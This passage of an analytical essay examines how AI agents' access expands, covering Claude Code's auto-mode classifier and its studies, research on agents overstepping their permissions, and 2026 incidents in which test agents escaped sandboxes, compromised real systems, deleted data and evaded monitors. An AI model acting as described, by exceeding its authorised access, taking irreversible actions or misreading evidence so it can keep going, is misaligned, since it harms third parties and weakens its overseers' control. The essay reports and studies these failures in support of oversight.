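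I don't think "overhang" is a neutral word for this gap, because it suggests that usable capacity is going unused. METR's estimate refers to tasks that the model completes half the time, so a programmer who doesn't let it work alone for long may simply have noticed how often it fails. Overhang is also a very permissive baseline, because nearly any extension of access looks modest compared with what the model could do.

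The Decoder reports that Anthropic advised policymakers against requiring approval of every agent action, because this adds friction without necessarily improving safety. A month later, Anthropic offered a replacement for most such approvals.

### A classifier that approves commands

By March 2026, Claude Code users were accepting 93% of permission prompts. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* attributes this partly to approval fatigue, in which people who approve requests all day stop paying close attention to them. Users tired of the prompts could confine Claude to a sandbox or turn off every check with a setting called "dangerously skip permissions". The sandbox takes effort to configure and breaks whenever a task needs the network.

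Auto mode was meant as a middle option between the two. Actions that only read files go ahead without a check, as do edits inside the project folder, which programmers can review later in their version history. Everything riskier, including shell commands and web requests, goes to a classifier. The classifier receives the user's messages and Claude's proposed action, but not Claude's explanations, which could lead it to a bad decision, or the web pages and files Claude has read, which might contain a prompt injection. A separate program scans those pages and files. If the classifier blocks an action, Claude looks for a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the decision goes to the user.

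The classifier works in two stages. The fast first stage alone blocked 8.5% of ordinary actions by Anthropic's staff and missed 6.6% of a set of real overreaching actions. Needlessly blocking about one action in twelve would drive most people back to skipping the checks, so a slower second stage reconsiders whatever the first flags. Adding it cut needless blocks to 0.4% but raised the share of missed overreach to 17%.

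Anthropic called the 17% "the honest number". It is based on only 52 actions, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The sample also leaves out overreach that nobody noticed, because it includes only actions that an employee had refused or a later check had flagged.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but misjudged whether the user had agreed to it. In one case, a user asked Claude to clean up a proposed code change, and the classifier treated this as permission to overwrite the project's shared history. In other cases, it relied on the user's earlier approval of something similar. The housing institute reasoned in the same way, but over a longer period and with people making the judgment.

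Anthropic wrote that auto mode was a substantial improvement for people who skipped all checks, but "arguably a regression" for people who read every prompt carefully. It was meant for people who skipped checks and for tasks where careful approval wasn't worth the trouble, and was "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure". The launch post, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, offered it as a research preview that customers had to switch on, and recommended using it in isolated environments.

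### The August study

Auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans on August 14, 2026. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) supports the change with several studies, including one that tested people.

Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor to do coding work in a test environment. The testers knew they were in a coding study but not which behavior it measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, while auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after seeing 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's rate stayed flat.

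Auto mode blocked 800 commands that testers approved, testers blocked six that auto mode allowed, and both allowed 110. Under these conditions, requiring approval from both the person and the classifier would have blocked 943 commands instead of 937, so human approval added almost nothing.

The test conditions favored the machine, though. The testers had no production database to lose and no colleagues to answer to. Programmers guarding their own work might catch more than 13.6%, but they would have to do much better to reach 89%. The commands were also plainly dangerous, whereas the 52 actions from March were real attempts by Claude to solve a user's problem and so are harder to judge. The rise from 83% caught in March to 89% in August is weak evidence of progress, because the two tests used different material.

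Approval rates are weaker evidence of fatigue than they seem. Anthropic reported in August that users approved 97% of commands, up from 93% in March, and took this as a sign that many click by reflex. But a fully attentive user would also approve 97% of commands if 97% were harmless, and the rate would rise as better models proposed fewer bad ones. Anthropic also notes that users reject 39% of the plans Claude submits for approval, which shows that they do read some things. But a programmer may reject a plan for being clumsy, which is rarely a concern with a command that lists files. The falling catch rate in the experiment is much better evidence, because the right answer there was always to refuse.

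According to settings data, by June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that let Claude run some kinds of shell command without asking. Some of these rules allowed any command. Many more allowed any program in a language such as Python, which gives Claude effectively the same access, since a Python program can also delete files. The share of users with such rules was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. About 62% of users had at some point bypassed permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and 25% of interactive sessions began with permission checks bypassed.

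Here the users themselves were extending access step by step. Someone who has approved forty Python scripts has a decent reason to add a rule that allows Python without asking. But that rule also covers the forty-first script, which may do something quite different. Auto mode partly reverses this by suspending the broadest rules while it runs.

Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. A model graded the sessions, and users were not randomly assigned to a mode. The comparison also covers only flagged sessions, so if one mode triggers more flags over trivial matters, its rate of serious harm will look lower.

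Outside firms supplied two more tests. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, wrote attacks to get past the classifier. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, the share of attacks it missed fell from 12% to 7%. Part of that test used attacks Anthropic had never seen. Trajectory Labs ran 720 prompt-injection attempts against three Claude models in auto mode, and none succeeded. That result is reassuring about the models, but it is weaker evidence about auto mode, because the average success rate was only 0.09% with no safeguards.

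Anthropic ran or commissioned all of these studies, which tested its own product. It published enough detail for readers to find the weak points, which many companies would not do, but it has an interest in the results. It reports that auto-mode users at its business customers complete about 25% more code changes, and people who don't have to wait for prompts also use more Claude. An independent group could repeat the tester experiment fairly cheaply, ideally with programmers working on code they care about.

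### From skipping checks to the average user

In March, Anthropic compared auto mode with having no checks. In August, it asked whether auto mode was at least as safe as "an average user clicking through prompts". The August comparison did not include careful reviewers, for whom auto mode had arguably been a regression, but Anthropic closed by recommending that people still review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

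| 2026 | Who gets auto mode | What Anthropic compares it with | Advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Team customers who switch it on, with Enterprise and API users to follow | Skipping all checks | Use it in isolated environments; keep careful human review for high-stakes infrastructure |
| August | New Claude Code sessions on Pro, Max and Team plans, by default | The average user of manual approval | Review high-stakes production changes yourself |
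| October | New sessions in most Claude apps on the same plans, by default | No new comparison; the published data cover Claude Code only | Unchanged |

The shift makes sense because a default applies to everybody, so permission prompts should be judged by how the typical user handles them, not by how an imaginary user who reads every one would. If testers miss 86% of dangerous commands and auto mode misses 11%, agents would have to attempt nearly eight times as many such commands in auto mode for the same number to get through. For the quarter of sessions that began with no checks, almost any check is an improvement. On this reading, Anthropic found that a safeguard had stopped working, said so, and replaced it with a better one.

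I think that reading is right about the average session in August, but it explains less well how that average came about. Anthropic designed the prompts, asked about so many harmless commands that people stopped reading, and offered the settings that turned the prompts off. The resulting inattention then became the standard for the next step. No step was dishonest, but a comparison with users' current behavior will always favor more autonomy if that behavior is getting worse. Anthropic could have compared auto mode with a version of Claude Code that asked only about the riskiest one action in fifty, but its August post contains no such test.

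The default also sets how much unattended work people consider normal. People in the February study moved to automatic approval gradually, after seeing what Claude did in hundreds of sessions. New customers on these plans now start with automatic approval. Manual approval is still available, and Anthropic didn't change the setting for anyone who had pinned a different default, but most people keep the settings they are given. In two years, few users will have worked any other way, and people will compare a proposal to let Claude run for a whole weekend with auto mode as it then exists, rather than with a person reading commands.

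Claude Code users can let a model approve commands, and they can also set a goal and let an evaluator model decide when Claude has reached it. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), the evaluator runs no commands and opens no files. It judges only what appears in the conversation, so a vague goal such as "finish the project" can pass because Claude says the project is finished. The permission classifier ignores Claude's own account of its work to avoid this problem.

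Auto mode mostly does well on the two tests for creep used earlier, because Anthropic announced the change of default, gave its reasons and published data. But in March the company had recommended isolated environments as a condition, and in its August announcement it neither repeated this nor explained why it no longer applied. The classifier may have improved enough to make isolation unnecessary for ordinary work, but if so, Anthropic should have said that.

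The evidence for October's extension is weaker. When Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps, it noted that the data in the article were specific to Claude Code. Those data describe programmers, who can go back to earlier versions of their edits, whereas an email that Claude sends to the wrong client can't be undone in that way. Anthropic says it used its findings to strengthen auto mode across all its products, which may well be true, but readers have no figures for the other apps.

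### What agents do with access they don't need

Inside Anthropic, auto mode stopped Claude from taking a role with full administrative control of the company's cloud account after an employee had asked for read-only access to billing data. No attacker was involved. Several groups have measured how often agents exceed what they were asked to do in this way. Their results matter to anyone approving an extension of access, because a request usually describes what the team intends to use a tool for, and the agent may use it for more.

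For *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026), Yang, Bu and colleagues wrote 544 scenarios in which an agent had six tools for one task. All six could do the job, but three had narrow permissions and three had broad ones. For example, to answer a question about a calendar, an agent might read the calendar or open the user's whole workspace, including email and files. The narrow tools sometimes failed for reasons unrelated to permissions, such as a dropped connection. Yang and colleagues counted a choice as over-privileged if the agent used a broad tool while an adequate narrow one remained untried.

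Six of the eleven models did this in more than 30% of scenarios. Rates ranged from below 10% for Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 to 64.9% for Qwen3-8B, a small open model. The better models seldom started with a broad tool, but they switched to one when they ran into problems. GPT-5.2 chose a broad tool immediately in 5 scenarios, after trying one narrow tool in 13, and after trying two in 35.

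I would not call it bizarre for an agent to turn to a broad tool after two narrower ones fail, since a person might do the same. But it means that an agent that hardly touches a broad tool in a demonstration may use it often when other tools are failing. An agent that works overnight will meet more dropped connections than one that works for 45 seconds, and nobody will be there to suggest trying another narrow tool first.

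Showing agents how much privilege each tool carries helps somewhat. Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026), in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, tested such labels by running the same scenarios on eight models. The labels lowered over-privileged choices by up to 19.3 percentage points, while irrelevant information in the same format did not. On most models, though, the labels alone mainly delayed the switch to broader tools until the agent had tried the narrow ones. Adding an instruction to use the least privilege worked better. In the best case, the share of scenarios that an agent completed without a broad tool rose from 18.8% to 51.1%.

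Agents also exceed their instructions in tasks that involve no choice of tools. In one scenario from *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a user asks for a quick tidy of a folder with five files. Two are junk, and another looks old but holds the only copy of the passwords to a live system. Three of the four coding products tested deleted that file.

Across about 7,500 runs, how often an agent overstepped depended more on the product than on the model inside it. OpenHands, which stops to ask before continuing, overstepped in 0.2% to 4.5% of runs, depending on the model. The three more permissive products, including Claude Code, overstepped in 5.4% to 27.7%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranged from 1.1% to 27.7%, depending on the product. The tests ran with permission checks off, so these are the rates before a mechanism like auto mode blocks anything.

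Qu and colleagues also found that, in a set of paired scenarios, Claude Code never overstepped when the prompt spelled out what it was allowed to touch, but did so in 17.1% of them when that paragraph was left out. This suggests that users can reduce overstepping by stating the limits. It also means that a test that states the limits will make an agent look safer than it is with most users, who leave them out.

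Two later studies estimated the rate of unauthorized actions at about one in five. *SNARE* (2026) found that 19.51% of harmless coding tasks led to them. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) found a rate of 19.2% over 6,864 runs, with four recent models in three harnesses. Its 286 tasks were based on 44 documented cases of agents exceeding their authority and covered ten areas, from travel to law. In one task, a user asks an agent to diagnose a programming error and consult a forum. The agent finds the answer but also posts the user's confidential code on the forum from the user's account.

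Neither figure measures how often agents overstep in ordinary use. Both groups built tasks around situations that encourage overstepping, and Zhang and colleagues deliberately left the forbidden action technically possible. However, they counted only actions they had listed beforehand and limited each run to five minutes, and longer tasks would offer more opportunities to overstep.

Agents overstepped about as often when the model reasoned a little (19.3%) as when it reasoned a lot (19.1%), and the rate had no relation to how many tasks a model completed. Waiting for smarter models may therefore not solve the problem. Agents also overstepped more often under everyday pressures (23.5%) than in response to malicious instructions (17.6%). This may be because developers have trained models heavily to resist prompt injection, and a deadline or an error message doesn't look like an attack.

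Agents overstepped in 14.0% of runs where they consulted the user before finishing, and in 21.6% of runs where they didn't. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for model, harness, effort and subject area, though runs with consultation may differ in other ways. The user was a program that answered every question and refused every proposal outside its instructions, whereas Claude Code's human users approve 97% of the requests they receive.

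## Incident reports from 2026 and the access that was withdrawn afterwards

The agents in those studies overstepped in tasks that researchers had built to tempt them. In 2026 agents also overstepped on real systems, and OpenAI and Anthropic published long accounts of the incidents. The accounts describe what access the companies had given the agents and why, which warnings staff received, and how much access the companies later withdrew.

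### What OpenAI gave its agents

In July 2026, OpenAI models got out of an isolated test environment and into outside systems, mainly those of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. A research model that OpenAI never meant to release did most of this, and GPT-5.6 Sol did some. OpenAI was testing them on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measures how well a model can find and exploit security flaws in software.

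According to a technical report by OpenAI, each agent had a computer with a command line and Python, since it could hardly do the tasks without one. Agents could install software packages through an internal OpenAI service that many of them shared. OpenAI also let some agents reason at far greater length than its products permit, and switched off safeguards that its customers get. It did this to measure the most the models could do, so that it could design suitable protections before release.

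The package service was itself a precaution, since it reduced agents' contact with the outside by sparing them from downloading packages directly from public sites. It also made installation more reliable. But the service needed its own internet connection to fetch the packages, so an agent with "no internet access" could still send requests to a machine that had it. The housing institute defended its sandbox in much the same way, as the safer of two options. After the incident, OpenAI chose a third option and removed the service from this environment.

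The long reasoning and the missing safeguards made the problem worse. The longer an agent could work, the more likely it was to probe its surroundings and join the unauthorized activity. Many agents were also stuck. The 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in messages they left one another on the package service. OpenAI later found that the harness and instructions it uses for ChatGPT can reduce the models' tendency to break into infrastructure during this test by a factor of more than 100.

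OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds that the company's software for monitoring models' written reasoning did not run on these tests. The current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI ran the tests with safeguards off in an environment that was not fully sealed. Switching off safeguards is reasonable if the environment is sealed, and small gaps in the environment may be tolerable while the safeguards are on.

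### Six weeks of warnings

In late May, a team at OpenAI saw an agent using the improvised message board and saw agents reaching the internet without permission. On June 27, a security tool flagged suspicious activity inside the research network. On-call staff traced it to ExploitGym and the message board, and advised that the test did not need to stop.

On July 4 the agents' heavy use took down the package service. Responders discovered the next day that someone had gained administrator-level control of it. They took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials and rebuilt it with tighter restrictions. Cybersecurity tests resumed on July 7. Agents were back on the internet on July 8 and compromised Hugging Face's systems between July 11 and 13. OpenAI linked its agents to the break-in on July 20, four days after Hugging Face had announced it.

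According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for the July 5 response did not know about the message board or understand the significance of the agents' messages. This resembles the structural secrecy that Vaughan found at NASA. The June alert was the kind of mixed signal she described, because a model that scans a network during a hacking test may be doing the test. The internet access in May was much less ambiguous, since OpenAI had explicitly ruled it out.

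Staff also seem to have made narrow decisions. On June 27 they considered whether to stop one test run, and on July 5 they repaired one service and closed the routes they had found. Neither decision required anyone to consider whether models this capable should share an internet-connected service at all. OpenAI has since promised clearer rules about when staff must escalate a concern, who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it, which suggests that the old rules left some of this unclear.

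OpenAI wrote in its technical report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", but in the summary it published the same day, it wrote that they "should have". The summary's wording fits the evidence better. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) likewise describes signs that the company "missed and failed to act on".

### Anthropic's open connection

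OpenAI disclosed its part in the break-in on July 21, and two days later Anthropic began checking its own cybersecurity tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that a review of 141,006 runs found six in which Claude had gained unauthorized access to real systems, belonging to three organizations. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access. But they did have internet access, because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, an outside firm that built the tests, and neither company knew. The two organizations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed the intrusions.

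In September Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, a January intrusion over a connection that nobody had approved. The first search had missed it, and it went unnoticed for about seven months, until staff came across it in August while collecting records for METR, which had agreed to conduct an independent review. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

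Anthropic was working hard on security for much of that time. In early April it made stronger defenses a company-wide priority, and it moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. But Anthropic acknowledges in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that this effort missed evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all". Anthropic wrote the instructions and Irregular built the environment, so each relied on the other to get the connection right.

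The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access for a hacking test, which was its standard practice at the time. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs the model went beyond the scope of the test and affected real people and organizations. The institute no longer enables internet access by default.

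Anthropic's first search found harmful access in about one run in 23,500, while the institute saw unsanctioned actions in about one in five. The tests and criteria differed, but most of the gap is probably because models in Anthropic's tests had fewer opportunities, since most of its test environments have no internet connection. A low rate across all of a company's tests is therefore weak evidence that models will behave safely in the runs where a barrier is missing.

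In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) disclosed a set of milder cases. Across these cases, Claude had submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have, worked around restrictions on data that required a fee or an access token, evaded limits in its own page-fetching tool, and exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic notified the agencies, briefed the White House, and judged the real-world impact of the cases it had found to be minimal. The disclosure prompted a White House directive telling AI companies to secure their systems, according to IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026).

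The October cases are milder but in one way closer to ordinary products, because they include Anthropic's internal use of Claude as well as tests. Customers are far more likely to ask an agent to fetch a page or fill in a form than to break into a network.

### Creep, error or misaligned models

Capability creep, ordinary security error and misalignment are all possible explanations for these incidents, and each explains a different part of what happened. Misalignment here means that the models pursued their tasks in ways their developers did not want.

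If the agents' access built up gradually, that would explain how sensible people came to run a dangerous test. OpenAI had a reason for everything it gave the agents, and the danger came largely from the combination. In its lessons for security, OpenAI writes that gaps often arise from "the combination of several seemingly unrelated changes over days or weeks", but it is writing about computer systems in general. It describes the test environment as it was just before the incident, without saying when staff added each part or who approved it.

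OpenAI had also tested and validated the sandbox, so someone had examined it as a system at least once. But the assumptions behind that assessment probably no longer held. OpenAI had set the restrictions according to its "understanding of the threat at the time", and its models then became good enough to defeat them.

Capability creep describes Anthropic's July incidents poorly, because nobody decided to open the connection. It better describes what happened at the British institute, where internet access had become a standard part of testing and the models had become more capable of doing harm with it.

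Security errors explain much of what happened in Anthropic's incidents. Anthropic believes that none of the four would have occurred if the environments had been isolated as intended. Errors also explain part of OpenAI's incident, since many agents shared the same credentials, monitoring did not cover the tests, and the people who needed to know did not learn how significant the May sightings were. But security errors do not explain why a model would use an open connection to attack strangers, or why some models stopped when others carried on.

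In July, Anthropic considered its incidents closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, largely because Claude had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation. By September, it had changed its mind and thought it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on Claude's own statements. It now saw the models as reckless and biased in their reasoning, interpreting evidence in whatever way justified continuing.

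Anthropic based this revision partly on experiments in which it restarted the models from various points in the recorded runs and changed the evidence they saw. Mythos 5 behaved much the same when there were clearer signs that the system was real, and stopped only when the signs were unambiguous. Opus 4.7 attacked significantly less often when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorized the attack. In July, Anthropic had been cautiously optimistic partly because an internal research model stopped by itself after recognizing that its target was real, but that model kept going in most of the reruns.

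Those experiments hold access constant and change what the model knows. Anthropic also compared different models with the same access. In a simulated hacking test that could only be solved by going out of bounds, Mythos 5 was willing to do something severely harmful roughly 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Better models would have reduced the danger, but 30% is still too high to rely on the model instead of closing the connection.

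OpenAI found evidence of misalignment in its training. Over one training run that contributed to the research model, agents increasingly probed their surroundings, particularly when their intended tools were missing or broken. Some earned rewards for probing, which reinforces the behavior, much as Nakano and colleagues had expected in 2021. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, investigated the incident independently, but they examined the models' alignment, not how the agents had gained access.

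A dated list of changes to OpenAI's test environment, with the reason for each and the person who approved it, would help greatly to distinguish creep from error. It would show whether anyone reconsidered the environment as a whole when the research model arrived. If someone did and judged it safe, the cause was a mistaken judgment, but if the approvers compared each new arrangement only with the previous one, the cause was creep. At Anthropic, whether it was creep or error depends on how the connection came to be open. Failing to check that a written requirement for isolation was met would be plain error, whereas leaving a connection in place after someone opened it for an earlier test would be closer to creep.

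Creep has the weakest support of the three explanations in the published evidence. The companies have also published the least about it, since they ran experiments on their models and audited their security but did not set out the history of their approvals.

### Taking access back

Once the companies understood what had happened, they withdrew access within hours or days. Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests on July 23, the day it found the first signs of trouble. OpenAI blocked ExploitGym on July 20 and initially cut off all outbound network access from its research sandboxes. Five days later, it stopped all training and use of the research model. Much of the work has since resumed on stricter terms.

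| Company | Withdrawn or paused | Position afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Outbound network access for research sandboxes | By late August, high-risk work could use only a cached web service where it was needed; other work could get live pages case by case |
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release | On August 26, some research work was slowly resuming; the largest planned run was still on hold |
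| Anthropic | Its own cybersecurity tests | Running again by August 31 |
| Anthropic | Outside partners' cybersecurity tests of unreleased models | Running again by August 31, without internet access by default |
| Anthropic | Higher-risk training environments | Most training had resumed by August 31; some environments still needed manual review or a better monitor |
| Anthropic | Live internet access for internal evaluations | Suspended in October |

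Southern (2026) reported in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that in October Anthropic suspended live web access for its internal evaluations after finding that Claude had submitted real forms and worked around websites' restrictions. The suspension went further than the August rules, which had made isolation the default only for cybersecurity tests.

Neither company said how much this cost. OpenAI reported "significant cost and delays to frontier research" and moved staff to security, safety and alignment. It also postponed its Astra model, but by November it had released both Astra and a successor. Axios reported in *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) that both companies were slowing or pausing some work but "neither is stopping".

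Withdrawing internet access can also reduce safety, because customers use Claude on the live web and a test without it may miss the behavior that Anthropic reported in October. In July, Anthropic had called for a broader discussion of how to weigh the realism of testing with internet access against the risk. Recorded or simulated websites can provide some of that realism, but a model may behave differently if a site looks fake.

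Some of the new rules put more of the burden of proof on those who want to continue, as the WebGPT researchers had recommended for web access. OpenAI expects staff who receive one of the most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. In June, the staff on call had let the test continue. If one of Anthropic's partners wants internet access for a test of an unreleased model, the two must first determine whether they can reliably detect and stop a run that exceeds its limits.

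How safe it is to restore access depends on the safeguards that replace the old limits, including the kind of monitor used. OpenAI now requires monitoring of written reasoning whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools in training or evaluations. Anthropic tested similar monitors of its own, which review transcripts afterwards, and found that they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated. Anthropic's new live monitors, which can block an action before it happens, caught such behavior reliably.

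Anthropic had already tried a broader reversal in the spring. It was adding training environments faster than it could vet them, so in April, despite heavy competitive pressure, it froze all changes to them for about a month, rechecked the existing ones and rebuilt its review process. Anthropic reports that during the freeze it flagged more than 10% of the environments for faults such as broken tasks or rewards that a model could earn by cheating, and reinstated them only after repairs. Some flawed environments still got through, in part because human reviewers had dismissed automated warnings as false alarms.

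These reversals came after Claude had harmed organizations, and they did not undo the harm. In the incident involving Opus 4.7, the model downloaded users' data in bulk and deleted records months before the connection was closed.

The companies also withdrew access mainly from their own research and test agents, which no customer depended on. Over the same period, Anthropic gave its customers' agents more freedom, making auto mode the default in Claude Code two weeks after it disclosed the first incidents. Anthropic can reasonably reply that its products have safeguards that the tests lacked. It found that auto mode's classifier would have blocked two of the three incidents it studied in depth, and that the cybersecurity classifiers on Claude Fable 5 would have blocked all three. Still, the summer's withdrawals are weak evidence that a company would take back access its customers rely on.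 OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT's browsing feature in 2023, but restored it within about three months.

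## Approval of successive changes in medicine, aviation and nuclear power

OpenAI and Anthropic have not published records of who approved each addition to their test environments, or what the approvers compared it with. US law requires makers of medical devices and operators of nuclear plants to keep records of this kind. Their regulators, like those in aviation, judge many designs by comparing them with earlier ones, so they have long had to deal with small differences that add up.

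### A hip implant with 95 ancestors

A 1976 law created the US system for reviewing medical devices before they go on sale. Congress intended makers of the riskiest devices to seek premarket approval, which requires clinical data. Makers of less risky devices could use a shorter route, called 510(k), by showing the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that a new device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market, called the predicate. The predicate may have reached the market by the same route, so a chain of predicates can lead back to a device from before 1976 that never had to pass a review.

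Congress also let some high-risk devices use the shorter route temporarily. In 1990 it told the FDA to set a schedule for ending this exemption, but 19 types of device still had it in December 2012, according to *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant* (Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg, 2013). They included metal-on-metal hips, in which a metal ball turns in a metal cup. (The FDA began requiring premarket approval for these hips in 2016.)

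In July 2008 the FDA cleared one such hip, DePuy's ASR XL, without a clinical study. DePuy described its application as a "line extension" of its existing cups, according to a copy of the record published by the consulting firm Innolitics. The company named at least four predicates, three of them its own products. Ardaugh and colleagues traced the hip's ancestry through 95 devices and more than five decades to three hips from before 1976. Those three had gone out of use long before 2008 because patients so often needed another operation.

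RAPS's *Regulatory 'Loophole' Allowing Unsafe Devices to be Marketed, Say Researchers* (2013) explains that the new hip's surface, metal-on-metal joint and large ball each resembled something in an earlier device, but no earlier device had all three. Ardaugh and colleagues called this a "split predicate". A reviewer who compares each feature with a different earlier device can miss a dangerous combination, just as someone who tests an AI system's tools one at a time can miss the lethal trifecta.

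Two months after the US clearance, Australia's joint replacement registry reported that surgeons were reoperating on patients with the device at a high rate. In 2010 the registry for England and Wales put the rate at about 13% within five years, more than four times the rate for all hip replacements. DePuy had already withdrawn the device in Australia in 2009, citing "declining demand". It began a US recall on August 23, 2010, according to FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall DEPUY ASR XL ACETABULAR CUP SYSTEM (UNI FEMORAL)* (2011).

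The law allowed all of this. A device can serve as a predicate unless the FDA formally removes it from the market or a court rules against it, so new devices can still be compared to a bad design that its maker withdrew voluntarily. Clearance meant only that the FDA considered the ASR XL no less safe than its predicates, and nobody had established how safe many of those were.

A single hip implant cannot show how often the 510(k) route fails, especially since Ardaugh and colleagues chose it because it had failed. Requiring a clinical trial for every small improvement would keep some good devices from patients for years. But better evidence was obtainable in this case, since the hip's high failure rate showed up in Australian data after nine months. In UCSF's *A Call to Prevent Unsafe, High-Risk Medical Devices From Reaching Patients* (2013), Rita Redberg, the hip paper's senior author, points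 out that even premarket approval does not always involve a randomized trial. She wants high-risk devices to go through both premarket approval and a randomized trial.

### Small changes to a device already on sale

The FDA uses a stricter baseline when a company modifies its own device. Under the FDA's *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Change* (2017), the manufacturer should compare the modified device with the version in its most recent clearance, however many smaller changes it has made since. The manufacturer first decides for itself whether a change needs a new clearance. A change needs one if it could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, or if it makes a major difference to the device's intended use. Manufacturers should assess simultaneous changes both separately and together.

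Suppose a cleared heart monitor misses 2% of emergencies, and a rise of 0.5 percentage points would count as significant. The manufacturer makes three changes, each of which adds 0.2 points. None looks significant compared with the version just before it, but the third brings the total increase over the cleared version to 0.6 points, so the manufacturer needs a new clearance. Its application should also describe relevant earlier changes, including those that did not need clearance at the time.

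This rule keeps the baseline fixed only until the next clearance. If the FDA clears the monitor at 2.6%, the manufacturer measures later changes from that figure. The agency examines the device at that point, but it asks whether the device is equivalent to a predicate, which may have changed in the same way.

Under the guidance, even a change meant to make a device significantly safer probably needs a new clearance, because a change large enough to help may also do harm. The housing institute justified its sandbox as a safety improvement, and OpenAI's package service was partly a precaution, so neither would have been exempt from review on those grounds. A manufacturer will probably also need a new clearance to sell a prescription device over the counter, but probably not to restrict an over-the-counter device to prescription use. By the same logic, an AI developer would need a review to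 remove a permission prompt but not to add one.

A companion document, not the 2017 guidance itself, covers software changes. For software that uses AI, the FDA has since developed another approach, in which it reviews a series of changes before the manufacturer makes them.

### AI devices and changes approved in advance

Most medical AI has reached the US market through comparison with earlier devices. In an early count, Healthcare Dive found that 96% of authorized AI devices had 510(k) clearance, while only three had gone through premarket approval. *FDA-cleared artificial intelligence and machine learning-based medical devices* (Muehlematter and colleagues, 2023) found that more than a third of the AI devices cleared between 2019 and 2021 had immediate predecessors without AI.

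Muehlematter and colleagues also found that the task often changed along the chain, especially in radiology. A program that looks for tumors might descend from one that sharpens scans. They considered this a safety concern, although only a few recalls might have involved the AI components. The small number is only mildly reassuring, since a doctor who overlooks a tumor because the software did may never realize that the software was at fault.

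Developers often improve an AI model by retraining it on new data, and under the ordinary rules each significant improvement could require a new application to the FDA. In December 2022 Congress gave the FDA explicit authority to approve a "predetermined change control plan", which describes future changes and how the company will test them. If the company follows the plan, it can make those changes without a new application. *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (FDA, 2024; reissued August 2025) explains what a plan should contain.

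A plan lists the specific changes, sets out the data, tests and passing scores for each, and assesses their benefits and risks. The company should test the device after each change on its own and after the planned changes in combination. It should compare the new version with both the original and the latest modified version. Comparison with the latest version can show which update caused a problem, while comparison with the original shows how much the device has changed overall. If a change fails its test and the company can't resolve the failure, it must leave the change out.

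The risk assessment should cover how each change affects the others and the cumulative impact of all the changes. This is close to a review of them as a whole, and it happens before the first one is made. The housing institute could have sought this kind of approval by describing its final assistant at the start.

To guard against long chains of predicates, the law requires any other company using the device as a predicate to compare its product with the version from before the planned changes. A modified version can serve as a predicate only after the FDA has cleared it in a later application.

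Under these plans, though, the company runs the tests and judges the results itself, and the FDA does not intend to reconsider changes that followed an approved plan. The plan must also keep the device within its intended use. A company could plan to retrain its software on data from more patients or make it work with another brand of scanner, but not to turn a program that examines skin into one that prescribes drugs. Much of the access that AI assistants gained between 2021 and 2026 would probably have fallen outside such a plan, because it let them do new kinds of work.

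### The flight-control software that outgrew its assessment

When Airbus announced a more efficient version of its A320, Boeing could either design a new aircraft or modify the 737, which it had been building for decades. It chose to modify the 737, and the result was the 737 MAX. Barkett and colleagues describe modification as faster and cheaper. It also let Boeing certify the MAX as a variant of the 737, which spared airlines the expense of simulator training for their pilots.

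The MAX had larger engines, which changed how it handled. To compensate, Boeing added software called MCAS, which could push the nose down without a command from the pilot. At first MCAS would act only when the nose pitched steeply upward, which was rare. During development Boeing gave it more control over the aircraft and had it rely on a single sensor to measure the angle of the nose relative to the airflow. According to Barkett and colleagues, each change was assessed and found acceptable. In October 2018 and March 2019, faulty sensor data caused MCAS to repeatedly push down the noses of two aircraft. Both crashed, killing 346 people.

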